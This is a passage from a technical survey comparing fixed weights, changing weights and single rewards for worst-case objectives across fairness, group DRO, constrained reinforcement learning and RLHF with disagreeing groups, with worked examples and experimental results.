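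They tested the method on handwritten digits. Each test used four versions of the images, such as the original and three with altered backgrounds. In each of 50 rounds they trained a small network at the current weights, and for comparison they ran the same procedure with the weights fixed at one quarter each. The figures are the 50 networks' average loss on the worst version:

| Set of image versions | Equal weights throughout | Changing weights |
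|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 2.06 | 1.38 |
| Shrunken images | 1.74 | 1.48 |
| Pixel noise | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Mixed | 1.46 | 1.36 |

Changing the weights helped a lot on backgrounds but hardly at all on pixel noise. We can infer little about the size of these gains from the theorem, because it assumes losses between 0 and 1, and the losses here exceed that range. Even for losses within the range, the theorem's second term is 0.235 with four contexts and 50 rounds.

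A second variant of the method, which trained on all four versions of each image at once, lowered the figure for backgrounds to 1.31. Averaging the predictions of its 50 networks then reduced the loss to 0.34. Because the loss is convex in the predictions, the averaged prediction can't have a higher loss than the networks have on average. Averaging would probably have helped networks trained at equal weights too, so the changing weights alone don't explain the 0.34.

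In these runs the weights started equal and settled at the same values each time. Larger steps reached those values sooner and gave lower losses. This looks like the one-parameter example rather than the three-model table, and it suggests that fixed weights might have worked about as well here if someone had known which to use. Training with the final weights from the start would have tested this directly, but none of the three baselines did that.

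Another of their experiments does separate the benefit of mixing solutions from the benefit of choosing the weights well. The task was to pick a few starting points in a network so that a message reaches as many other points as possible in the worst of several random versions of the network. One baseline optimised the average over the versions. Another mixed solutions found with randomly perturbed weights, which were on average as far from equal as the game's weights. On a network of Wikipedia votes, the message reached 82.3 people in the worst case with the average-based solution, 83.4 with the random mixture and 94.3 with the game. On a small network with every pair connected, the figures were 3.1, 22.0 and 36.3. Random mixing accounted for more than half of the game's gain over the average-based solution on the small network, but only about a tenth on the Wikipedia one.

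### One gradient step at a time

Fifty complete training runs are already too many for a large model. The group DRO algorithm from Sagawa and colleagues fits the whole game into a single run. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw a context at random, and then an example from that context.
2. Multiply the context's weight by exp(η × the example's loss) and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
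3. Take one gradient step on the example, scaled by the context's weight.

In practice the algorithm uses small batches, and its running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training. An earlier method picked the context with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it sometimes unstable, and they attribute their algorithm's stability to its gradual updates.

For convex losses, they prove that the averaged parameters have an expected error of at most

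2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² ln m) / T),

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ bound the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. The error falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. MinimaxFair has the same rate, but its T counts complete training runs, while this T counts single gradient steps. The factor of m in front turned out to be avoidable, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*.

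The adversary needs more information per step than the learner. One example, drawn from a context picked according to the current weights, gives the learner a gradient that is correct on average. The adversary has to compare all the contexts, but one example provides information about only one of them. In Bai and colleagues' analysis, sampling more contexts per step improves the adversary's part of the error bound but not the learner's.

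None of these convergence proofs covers a whole neural network. Averaging the parameters of two good networks may not give a good one, and Sagawa and colleagues don't use the average. They evaluate the version saved during training with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a newer variant and acknowledges that the variant's 1/√T rate holds only if the network's internal representation stays fixed.

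The methods also differ in what they produce. MinimaxFair needs its changing weights to generate a mixture, whereas Group DRO ends with one network, so its changing weights can only steer training towards a good one. If the problem resembles the three-model table, that network may be A or B. How well Group DRO works in practice depends heavily on regularisation, which concerns generalisation rather than the game.

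### Three fields with the same game

Research on fairness, robustness and sample efficiency has converged on this game. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, present multi-distribution learning as a framework that covers minimax fairness and group DRO. They note that every algorithm then known for it searches for an approximate equilibrium of the game. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) has almost the same structure as MinimaxFair. A learner fits the best model to the current weights, an adversary adjusts them with exponential updates, and the output is a uniform mixture. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), most earlier algorithms for the case where no model is perfect also simulate such a game.

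The fields use changing weights for different purposes. In multi-distribution learning, the algorithm decides which context to sample next, so the adversary's choices direct data collection as well as training, and the aim is to use few samples in total. Work on minimax fairness focuses on the worst-off group of people and usually starts from an existing dataset, which rules out saving samples this way. Group DRO is for a developer who doesn't know which mixture of contexts a model will face and who normally wants to deploy one network.

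One very difficult context can dominate the maximum, so a robustness researcher may also want to soften it. Zhang and colleagues do this by minimising the average of the k largest context losses, which means the adversary in the game can't give any context a weight above 1/k.

Fairness researchers have the opposite worry, that the maximum error doesn't reflect how the other groups fare. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, propose minimising the largest group error first, then the second largest among the models that remain, and so on. They also found that this goal is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose one model has group errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.52, 0 and 0.5. The first is the only exact minimax solution, even if mixtures are allowed. A half-and-half mixture has errors of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25, so its largest error is within 0.01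 of the optimum, but the third group's error rises from 0 to 0.25. MinimaxFair's guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows either outcome. A developer who needs the third group's error to stay below 0.1 has to state that limit separately.

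## The view that no single reward function can express the requirement

MinimaxFair and group DRO both change the weights during training. In reinforcement learning, developers usually choose one reward function before training and keep it fixed. Under Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, which suggests that one fixed reward function should be enough. The third view is that a worst-case requirement is a counterexample to this hypothesis.

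The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). An agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward is scalar (a single number) and Markovian (dependent only on the current state and action). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return J(π) is the expected sum of γ^t R(s_t, a_t) over all steps t, where the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

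We can represent several contexts by giving one MDP several reward functions R_1, ..., R_k. The return of policy π under R_i, written J_i(π), measures how well the policy does in context i. A higher return corresponds to a lower loss, so the worst context is the one with the smallest J_i.

### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward, with the same states and actions, can rank every policy as a task with k rewards R_1, …, R_k does. They prove that if such a reward exists, some weighted sum Σ w_i R_i with constant weights gives the same ranking. So if no weighted sum gives the ranking a requirement calls for, no scalar Markovian reward does either.

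The proof represents each policy by its discounted visit counts, which are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. The expected return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so every J_i is a linear function of the counts. Suppose a reward R reproduces a ranking that depends only on J_1, ..., J_k. Two policies with the same value for every J_i tie in the ranking, so they must have the same return under R. The return under R is also linear in the counts, and a linear function that can change only when some J_i changes must be a weighted sum of the J_i, plus a constant.

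Ranking policies by their smallest return fails this test. In the earlier example, a policy chooses once between two actions, which return 1 and 0 in one context and 0 and 1 in the other. Each action has a worst-case return of 0, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss has a worst-case expected return of 0.5. Under any single reward function, the coin toss's expected return is the average of the two actions' returns, so it can't be higher than both.

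One exception is when the same context has the lowest return under every policy, so its reward alone expresses the requirement. Skalse and Abate's corollary omits another exception, when all contexts rank the policies identically. For example, if J_2 is always twice J_1 and both can be positive or negative, neither return is always the lower one, but R_1 alone still ranks the policies correctly.

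Another of their corollaries shows that no reward can rank policies by how many lower limits on return they meet, provided that some policies meet a given limit and others miss it. The number of limits met is a whole number, whereas any reward that distinguishes between policies gives a continuous range of returns, because an agent can blend policies in any proportion. A further corollary shows that a reward cannot express the goal of maximising one return while keeping another above a limit, except in special cases where the two rewards rank policies identically, no policy gets above the limit, or every policy meets it.

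The looser standard for a threshold requirement is that every acceptable policy outscores every unacceptable one. A single reward function can easily meet it when only one context has a minimum return, because the reward for that context already separates the policies correctly. When two contexts have minimums, usually no single reward function can. Suppose the agent with the two actions must have a return of at least 0.4 in both contexts. It then has to choose the first action with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. But its expected reward is a linear function of that probability, so either always choosing the first action or always choosing the second scores at least as well as any acceptable policy, and both are unacceptable.

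Skalse and Abate's theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining people's preferences. Harsanyi assumed that each person maximises an expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In the MDP version, the contexts' returns replace the people's utilities. This version needed a new proof because Harsanyi allowed every gamble over finitely many outcomes, while an MDP can have infinitely many histories and its policies can produce only some of the gambles over them. The parallel makes the result less surprising, because asking for the best worst case is like judging a society by its worst-off member, which a fixed weighted sum of utilities doesn't do.

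A computer can still optimise the worst case, because the smallest return is a single number for each policy, even though it isn't an expected sum of step-by-step rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest replacing it with a smooth approximation and following the gradient. That gradient is a weighted sum of the contexts' gradients, and the weights change as the returns change, as in the second view.

However, their particular approximation averages the returns with weights proportional to e^(−αJ_i), so it can fall when one of the returns rises. With α = 5, returns of 0 and 0.5 give 0.038, but returns of 0 and 1 give 0.007. Training could therefore reject an improvement in the better context.

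### A constraint that needs a coin toss

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) gives an example where no single reward function can pick out the best policy, let alone rank all policies.

The MDP has a left state, where the agent can stay or move right, and a right state, where it can only stay. Each action earns a base reward and a constraint reward. Staying left earns 0 of each, staying right earns 1 of each, and moving right earns a base reward of 1 and a constraint reward of −1. The agent should maximise its base return while keeping its constraint return at or above 0. The discount is 0, so only the first step counts, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75.

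If the agent stays left with probability p, its base return is 1 − 0.75p and its constraint return is 0.75p − 0.5. The constraint requires p to be at least 2/3. Since the base return falls as p rises, 2/3 is also the best choice:

| Policy in the left state | Base return | Constraint return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

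The rewards can be combined into one, the base reward plus λ times the constraint reward. On the left, staying then earns 0 and moving earns 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it always stays and earns half of what it could. At λ = 1, every policy scores 0.5, including the ones that break the constraint.

The multiplier λ = 1 is correct in the sense of the duality argument for fixed weights, since the best policy is among the optimal ones there. It just doesn't help the agent find that policy. Nor would a cleverer reward, because in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and neither deterministic policy is the one the developer wants here. (A KL penalty would break the tie, but it depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it isn't a fixed reward for states and actions.)

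The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. If the probability of starting on the left is 0.6, the best p is 1/3. If that probability were 0.75, the same policy would have a constraint return of −0.25. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

Szepesvári points out that writing the constrained problem in terms of the visit counts makes it a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently if policies may randomise. Requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem much harder. So a developer can state the task precisely and a computer can solve it, but no single reward on the same states and actions specifies it.

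### Giving the agent a memory

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the same problem in a less artificial task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, and so spends a third of its time in each place.

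A weighted reward gives the agent 1 at the base, λ_1 in region 1 and λ_2 in region 2. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, and may never visit one of the regions. If λ_1 is above 1 and larger than λ_2, the agent stays in region 1 forever. If both multipliers equal 1, all three places give the same reward and every policy is optimal.

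Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(s, λ) that is optimal for each setting of the multipliers. After training, the multipliers keep changing. At the end of each short period, or epoch, the system applies the update

λ_i ← max(λ_i + η(c_i − average reward for region i), 0),

where c_i is the required share of time. This is essentially MinimaxFairRelaxed's penalty update, but now it runs during deployment. Each multiplier works as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind in a region.

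Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run average rewards meet all the limits. Its average on the main objective is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B bounds the size of the constraint terms. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every limit and that the averages from each epoch are unbiased. The guarantees do not cover the policy at any given moment. In a simulation of the three-place task, the agent never spent exactly a third of an epoch in region 1, although its average over all epochs was a third.

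They also trained an agent to monitor four regions of a square for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. In all 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, the agent met every requirement.

This solution is convincing for a patrolling robot, which can make up for lost time, but it suits a medical model less well. The developer would have to measure losses in every hospital after deployment, where correct diagnoses may take months to arrive. The solution would also allow a hospital to get poor predictions for a while, as long as good ones followed.

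The reward that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use still changes with the multipliers. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, instead add the accumulated constraint violation, z, to the state and keep one reward function throughout:

r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the violation after the action. The function Φ is 0 when z is negative, rises quadratically until z reaches some level W, and then rises in a straight line. With W = 10 and a final slope of 2, a further violation of 1 costs 0.1 if z is 0, 1.1 if z is 5, and 2 if z is above 10. Over a whole run the Φ terms cancel except for the last, so the agent maximises its total ordinary reward minus a penalty on its final violation.

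For MDPs with finitely many states, Yu and colleagues prove that with high probability the lost reward and the total violation over T steps grow no faster than roughly √T. Running four times as long roughly doubles the bound on total violation and halves the bound on violation per step. They assume that every state worth returning to is reachable from the others, that some optimal policy needs no memory, and that the developer knows a margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint.

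These remedies narrow where the impossibility result applies in practice without contradicting Skalse and Abate, whose definition keeps the state space fixed. A single reward can enforce a limit on a long-run average if the agent can see how far it has exceeded that limit so far.

### One reward for people who disagree

A different impossibility theorem concerns rewards learned from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of responses. They assume that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability e^(r_1)/(e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)), where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards of the two responses. When groups disagree, a model fitted to their pooled comparisons weights each group by its share of the data, as empirical risk minimization (ERM) does.

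*MaxMin-RLHF* gives a lower bound on how much this costs a group. The cost is the gap between the best score the group could get from a language model trained on its own reward and the score it gets from the model trained on the pooled reward, with both scores including the KL penalty. The proof supports the bound

gap ≥ λ_ψ ε²(1 − η)² / (64 β² L_π D²).

Here η is the group's share of the data, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. The published formula leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared, but the derivation squares it. The derivation assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, whose size is at most D, and λ_ψ measures how well those features distinguish rewards. It also assumes that the model gives every response a probability of at least c, with L_π = 1/c, and that there is enough data to fit the pooled preferences exactly.

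With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, the bound is 16 times larger for the minority. But the bound may be tiny for both groups, because a real language model gives many possible responses almost no probability, which makes L_π enormous, so the theorem is better evidence of who loses from pooling than of how much they lose.

It also doesn't show that using a single reward causes the shortfall. When groups disagree, any one policy will give at least one of them less than a policy trained for it alone would. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite preferences, the max-min policy gives each group 0.5 instead of 0.62. Yet a single reward that weights the groups equally produces that policy, because the KL penalty leaves only one optimum.

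The experiments support a similarly limited conclusion. In a small test, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. One group, accounting for 80% of the preference data, liked positive reviews, and the other liked short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced positive and concise ones.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and simulated users whose preferences came from GPT-4. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. As the first group's share grew, the pooled reward model predicted the second group's preferences less and less well:

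| Ratio of first group to second | Reward accuracy, first group | Reward accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At majority-to-minority ratios of 2:1 and above, the reward model was less accurate than chance on the minority's preferences. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. At a ratio of 10:1, the model trained on the pooled reward won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. The max-min model won 57.5% and 60.0%, respectively.

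A fairer comparison for max-min training is the pooled reward at a 1:1 ratio, which weights the groups equally. Its win rates were 56.0% and 52.0%. Across this and two other pairs of groups, the max-min model beat the equal mixture by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points for one group and by 2.0 to 8.0 points for the other. These differences are modest, and the test used only 50 prompts. The experiment is good evidence against weighting groups by how much data they supply. It doesn't rule out a single reward with better weights, because it covered only a few ratios and included no search for the best one.

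### Replies from defenders of reward

One reply builds on Skalse and Abate's weaker standard, which any deterministic policy without memory can meet. The developer assigns a reward of 0 to the action the policy would take in each state and −1 to any other action, but must already know the policy to do this.

The construction fails for policies that must randomise. A reward makes certain actions optimal in each state, and any mixture of those actions is also optimal. So no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. The same is true of the coin toss in the monitoring task.

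A better reply is to let the reward change during learning, as Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) do in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They consider goals that minimise a convex function of a policy's visit counts. The worst-case requirement qualifies, because each return is linear in the counts and the largest of several linear functions is convex. Like Skalse and Abate, they show that a fixed reward can't capture every goal of this kind.

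Their method is a game between two players. One sets the reward for every state and action, and the other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for that reward. The first player then adjusts the reward based on how often the policy visits each state and action, and the process repeats. If both players' average regret falls as 1/√K over K rounds, the averaged visit counts achieve a value within about 1/√K of the best possible. For a worst-case requirement, this is the learner–adversary game of the second view, with an agent in place of a classifier.

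Averaged visit counts have the advantage of defining a single policy, whereas MinimaxFair outputs a collection of models. In each state, the agent takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. This works well in small MDPs, where a table can hold the counts. For large neural networks, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider finding a compact description of the average policy a difficult problem in its own right.

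The title *Reward is Enough* is therefore accurate only if "reward" can mean a numerical signal that someone keeps adjusting. Such a signal is enough to train the agent, but the rule for adjusting it contains the requirement that no fixed reward could express.

### Which assumption a worst-case requirement breaks

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for a reward function to represent them. The preferences are over gambles, where the outcome of a gamble is a history, a finite sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

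- **Completeness**: the person can compare any two gambles, and may be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity**: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence**: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- **Continuity**: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
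- **Temporal γ-indifference**: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount γ, which depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one return subject to a limit on another can break both independence and continuity. Each gamble can be written as a pair of numbers, its expected main return and its expected constraint return, where the second must be at least 0. A = (0.5, 0) is better than B = (1, −1) because B violates the limit. Mixing each half and half with C = (0, 1) turns A into (0.25, 0.5) and B into (0.5, 0). Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B has the higher main return, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

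The printed example for continuity contains an easily corrected error. In the corrected version, A is better than (0, 0), which is better than the unacceptable B. Any mixture of A and B that includes some of B breaks the limit, so none is exactly as good as (0, 0).

Maximising the smallest expected return violates only independence. The gambles (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a worst return of 0, so the developer is indifferent between them. Independence requires the developer to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with (0, 1). But the first mixture is (0.5, 0.5), with a worst return of 0.5, while the second is still (0, 1), so the developer prefers the first. Completeness and transitivity hold because every gamble has a single score, its worst return, and continuity holds because that score changes without jumps as the mixing proportion changes. If all the contexts use the same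 discount, temporal γ-indifference also holds, because the two gambles it compares have the same expected return in every context.

A pass-or-fail requirement also violates independence. If the minimum is 0.4 in both contexts, (0.5, 0.5) passes and (1, 0) fails. Mixing each equally with (0, 1) reverses the results, because the first becomes (0.25, 0.75) and fails, while the second becomes (0.5, 0.5) and passes.

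Whether it is a mistake to break independence depends on how the developer views the coin toss. If the system tosses a coin for every prediction, users in both contexts face the same expected loss, and it seems reasonable to prefer this to certain failure in one context. A developer could instead score each complete run by its own worst return and then average the scores. This satisfies independence and makes a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) worth 0, the same as either option.

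Scoring each run separately violates temporal γ-indifference instead. Suppose an agent acts twice, each time choosing one of two contexts in which to earn a point. To guarantee a worst return of 1, it has to remember its first choice and pick the other context the second time. If it tosses a coin each time, its worst return averages only 0.5, because half the time both points go to the same context.

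Skalse and Abate offer this need for memory as the intuition behind their theorem, but it doesn't fit the requirement they study. That requirement concerns expected returns, for which Szepesvári shows that a policy without memory can match any policy with memory if it can randomise. When the developer scores each run separately, memory solves the problem completely. The agent keeps the running totals in its state, and the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the smaller total.

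## The view that generalisation matters more than the objective

The arguments about fixed weights, changing weights and rewards all assume that different objectives favour different models. This assumption can fail for large neural networks, because they often fit every training example.

If a model has zero loss on every training example, its training loss is zero in every context. Losses can't be negative, so this model minimises the average loss across contexts, every weighted average and the maximum. Any other model with zero loss on the training data scores the same on all of these objectives, even if one of the two fails on new inputs from some context.

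In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water. A network could learn to recognise the birds, or it could learn to recognise the backgrounds and memorise the exceptions, only 56 of which are waterbirds on land. Either way it would label all 4,795 training images correctly, but a network that relied on backgrounds would mislabel most new images of waterbirds on land.

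A context's generalisation gap is its loss on new inputs minus its average loss on the training examples. When the training loss is zero in every context, the worst-context loss on new inputs is the largest of these gaps, and reweighting the training losses does not measure it.

### When the average and the worst case agree

The average and the worst case can also have the same solution when no model fits perfectly. Suppose one allowed model has zero regret in every context, meaning that no other allowed model has a lower loss in any of them. This model minimises Σ w_i L_i for any weights. If all the weights are positive, any other minimiser must have the same loss as this model in each context, because it can't offset a higher loss in one with a lower loss in another. Every model that minimises the average is then a minimax solution, and it also meets any set of loss limits that an allowed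 model can meet.

In the earlier one-parameter example, with L_1 = θ² and L_2 = 2(θ − 1)², the two losses are minimised at different values of θ, so the weights matter. But a larger model that can distinguish the contexts from its inputs can use θ = 0 in context 1 and θ = 1 in context 2. Both losses are then zero, and any positive weights lead to this model.

Some conflicts remain however large the model is. The answer to the earlier question is yes in one context and no in the other, so no model can be right in both unless the input reveals the context. The same is true when two groups of users want different answers to the same prompt. The objective then determines which context or group the model serves worse, even with unlimited data. The case for generalisation is much stronger in tasks like recognising birds, where the correct label doesn't depend on the background and a good enough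 model would succeed in every context.

### Why reweighted training can end at the same model

Even if models tie, ERM and group DRO might arrive at different ones that fit the data. Zhai and colleagues rule this out under certain conditions. They study "generalised reweighting", in which each training example has a weight that may change at every step, and training follows the gradient of the weighted loss. ERM, fixed weightings and group DRO are all special cases.

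Their simplest theorem covers linear regression with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. The gradient from an example is its prediction error times its input vector, so each training step changes the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. The weights affect which combination, but the total change always lies in the space that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one change in that space fits all the labels, so every reweighting method that starts from the same parameters and brings the training loss to zero reaches the same solution.

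Suppose a linear model is trained on one input from each of two contexts, x_1 = (1, 0, 1) and x_2 = (0, 1, 1), both with the label 3. Many parameter vectors fit them, including (3, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3). Training that starts from zero can reach only linear combinations of x_1 and x_2, and (1, 1, 2) is the only such combination that fits. Putting 99% of the weight on context 1 changes the path and speed of training but not the final parameters. On a new input (0, 0, 1), which has only the feature that the contexts share, this model predicts 2. The vector (0, 0, 3), which relies on the shared feature alone, would predict 3, but training from zero cannot reach it with any positive weights on the two contexts.

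The training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weights converge to positive values. Group DRO's weights tend to converge when the model can fit all the training data, because the factor in its exponential update approaches 1 as the loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues checked the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, equal group weights and group DRO converged to the same parameters.

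For squared loss, the result extends to fully connected neural networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models throughout training. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network shrinks to zero.

Classification needs a separate argument, because the usual logistic loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, the *direction* of the parameter vector converges to the one that separates the two classes with the largest margin, regardless of how the training examples are weighted. The proof doesn't carry over to wide networks trained without regularisation, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow.

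Regularisation, which here means a penalty for moving the parameters far from their starting point, can make the weights matter again. But Zhai and colleagues show that a weak penalty is not enough. For a wide network with squared loss, if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order √ε. The two-input example behaves similarly. Suppose the objective is half the weighted squared error plus μ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector:

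| Penalty μ | Weights on contexts 1 and 2 | Prediction for x_1 | Prediction for x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.99 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.26 |

At μ = 0.01, the model nearly fits both labels, and the weights hardly change its predictions. At μ = 1, it fits neither label, and the weights determine where it does worse.

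Zhai (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* that the theorem also doesn't apply when training examples are added or deleted. If we delete x_2, training from zero ends at (1.5, 0, 1.5), which predicts 1.5 for x_2 instead of 3. If x_2 keeps any positive weight, however small, training still eventually reaches (1, 1, 2). So the theorem covers giving the majority's examples less weight, but not deleting some of them to balance the contexts.

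The loss function matters too. Zhai and colleagues cite a result that, for linear classifiers, replacing the logistic loss with one that falls off more slowly makes the final model depend on the weights.

These theorems explain well why reweighting can fail, but they describe the end of very long training in models simpler than those in use. We can't infer from them what happens when an image classifier's training is stopped early.

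### The group DRO experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested the argument on standard networks, using ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. In each dataset, a feature that should be irrelevant predicts the label for most examples, and each combination of label and feature is a group:

| Dataset | Label | Misleading feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
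| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

They trained each network in the standard way until it fitted the data, then repeated the experiment with stronger regularisation. The figures below are percentages of test examples classified correctly in the worst group:

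| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, every network correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in even its worst group. Group DRO did little or no better than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the argument predicts.

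Waterbirds is an exception. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 17 points higher. Both networks fitted all the training images, so neither objective distinguished between them, yet training with group DRO produced the better one. Zhai and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because ResNet50 is neither linear nor a very wide fully connected network.

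The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, which stopped the networks from fitting all the training data. ERM fit the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the *training* data fell to 35.7% and 40.4%. Group DRO's stayed at 97.5% and 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test data.

The two influences are easiest to separate on CelebA. Switching from ERM to group DRO under standard training left worst-group accuracy unchanged. Adding the penalty to ERM lowered it by 3.3 points, while doing both raised it by 45.6 points. The objective matters a great deal once the model can no longer satisfy every objective at once.

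Group DRO with early stopping had slightly lower average test accuracy than ERM, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. But the kind of regularisation that worked depended on the network. For BERT on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty on the parameters did not.

The early-stopping results also understate how well ERM can perform. In the comparison described earlier, where Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO led ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds, compared with 79 in the early-stopping results. It still led by 11 points on MultiNLI.

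Equal group weights scored 13 points lower than group DRO on MultiNLI in that comparison. Sampling error was about 1.5 points for each, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Equal weighting gave each example in that group about 23 times the weight it has in ERM. Both methods used the same data and group labels, so the weighting rule itself made a large difference here.

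Even with a strong regularisation penalty, group DRO generalised unevenly across groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group but by only 1.0 in the largest, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adjusting for group size.

### Limits that hold only on the training data

A threshold requirement has the same weakness, because a model that fits the training data perfectly appears to meet any limit. Delaney, Fu and colleagues demonstrate this in *OxonFair* (2024) with a method from Fairlearn, a fairness software package. The method repeatedly changes the penalty for errors on individual training examples until the classifier identifies a similar share of actual positives in each group.

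With default settings, a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset had 100% accuracy and no difference between groups on the training data, but a difference of 8.8 percentage points on the test data. The test difference was 7.5 points for a random forest on the same dataset and 11.8 points for a third classifier, trained on data about heart attacks. None of the three made errors in training, so the method had nothing to correct.

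OxonFair instead takes a trained classifier and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group, using validation data held out from training. The differences on test data were then 1.1, 3.3 and 2.9 points. Accuracy stayed the same for the first two classifiers and fell from 89% to 87% for the third. For two of the three, the difference was larger on test data than on validation data, so a developer with a strict limit would still need to aim below it.

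This is a strong argument for measuring the loss in each context on held-out data before deciding whether a model is acceptable. It is weaker evidence against training-time methods in general, because the default settings let the classifiers fit all the training data.

### Better baselines

Zhai and colleagues also cite two large comparisons from 2021, the DomainBed study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and the WILDS benchmark by Koh and colleagues. In most cases, methods designed for changes between training and deployment did not beat ERM on realistic data, even with early stopping. Zhai and colleagues relay one explanation, that earlier papers had not tuned ERM well enough. Delaney and colleagues cite a similar result from medical imaging, where Zong and colleagues found that the best training-time fairness methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

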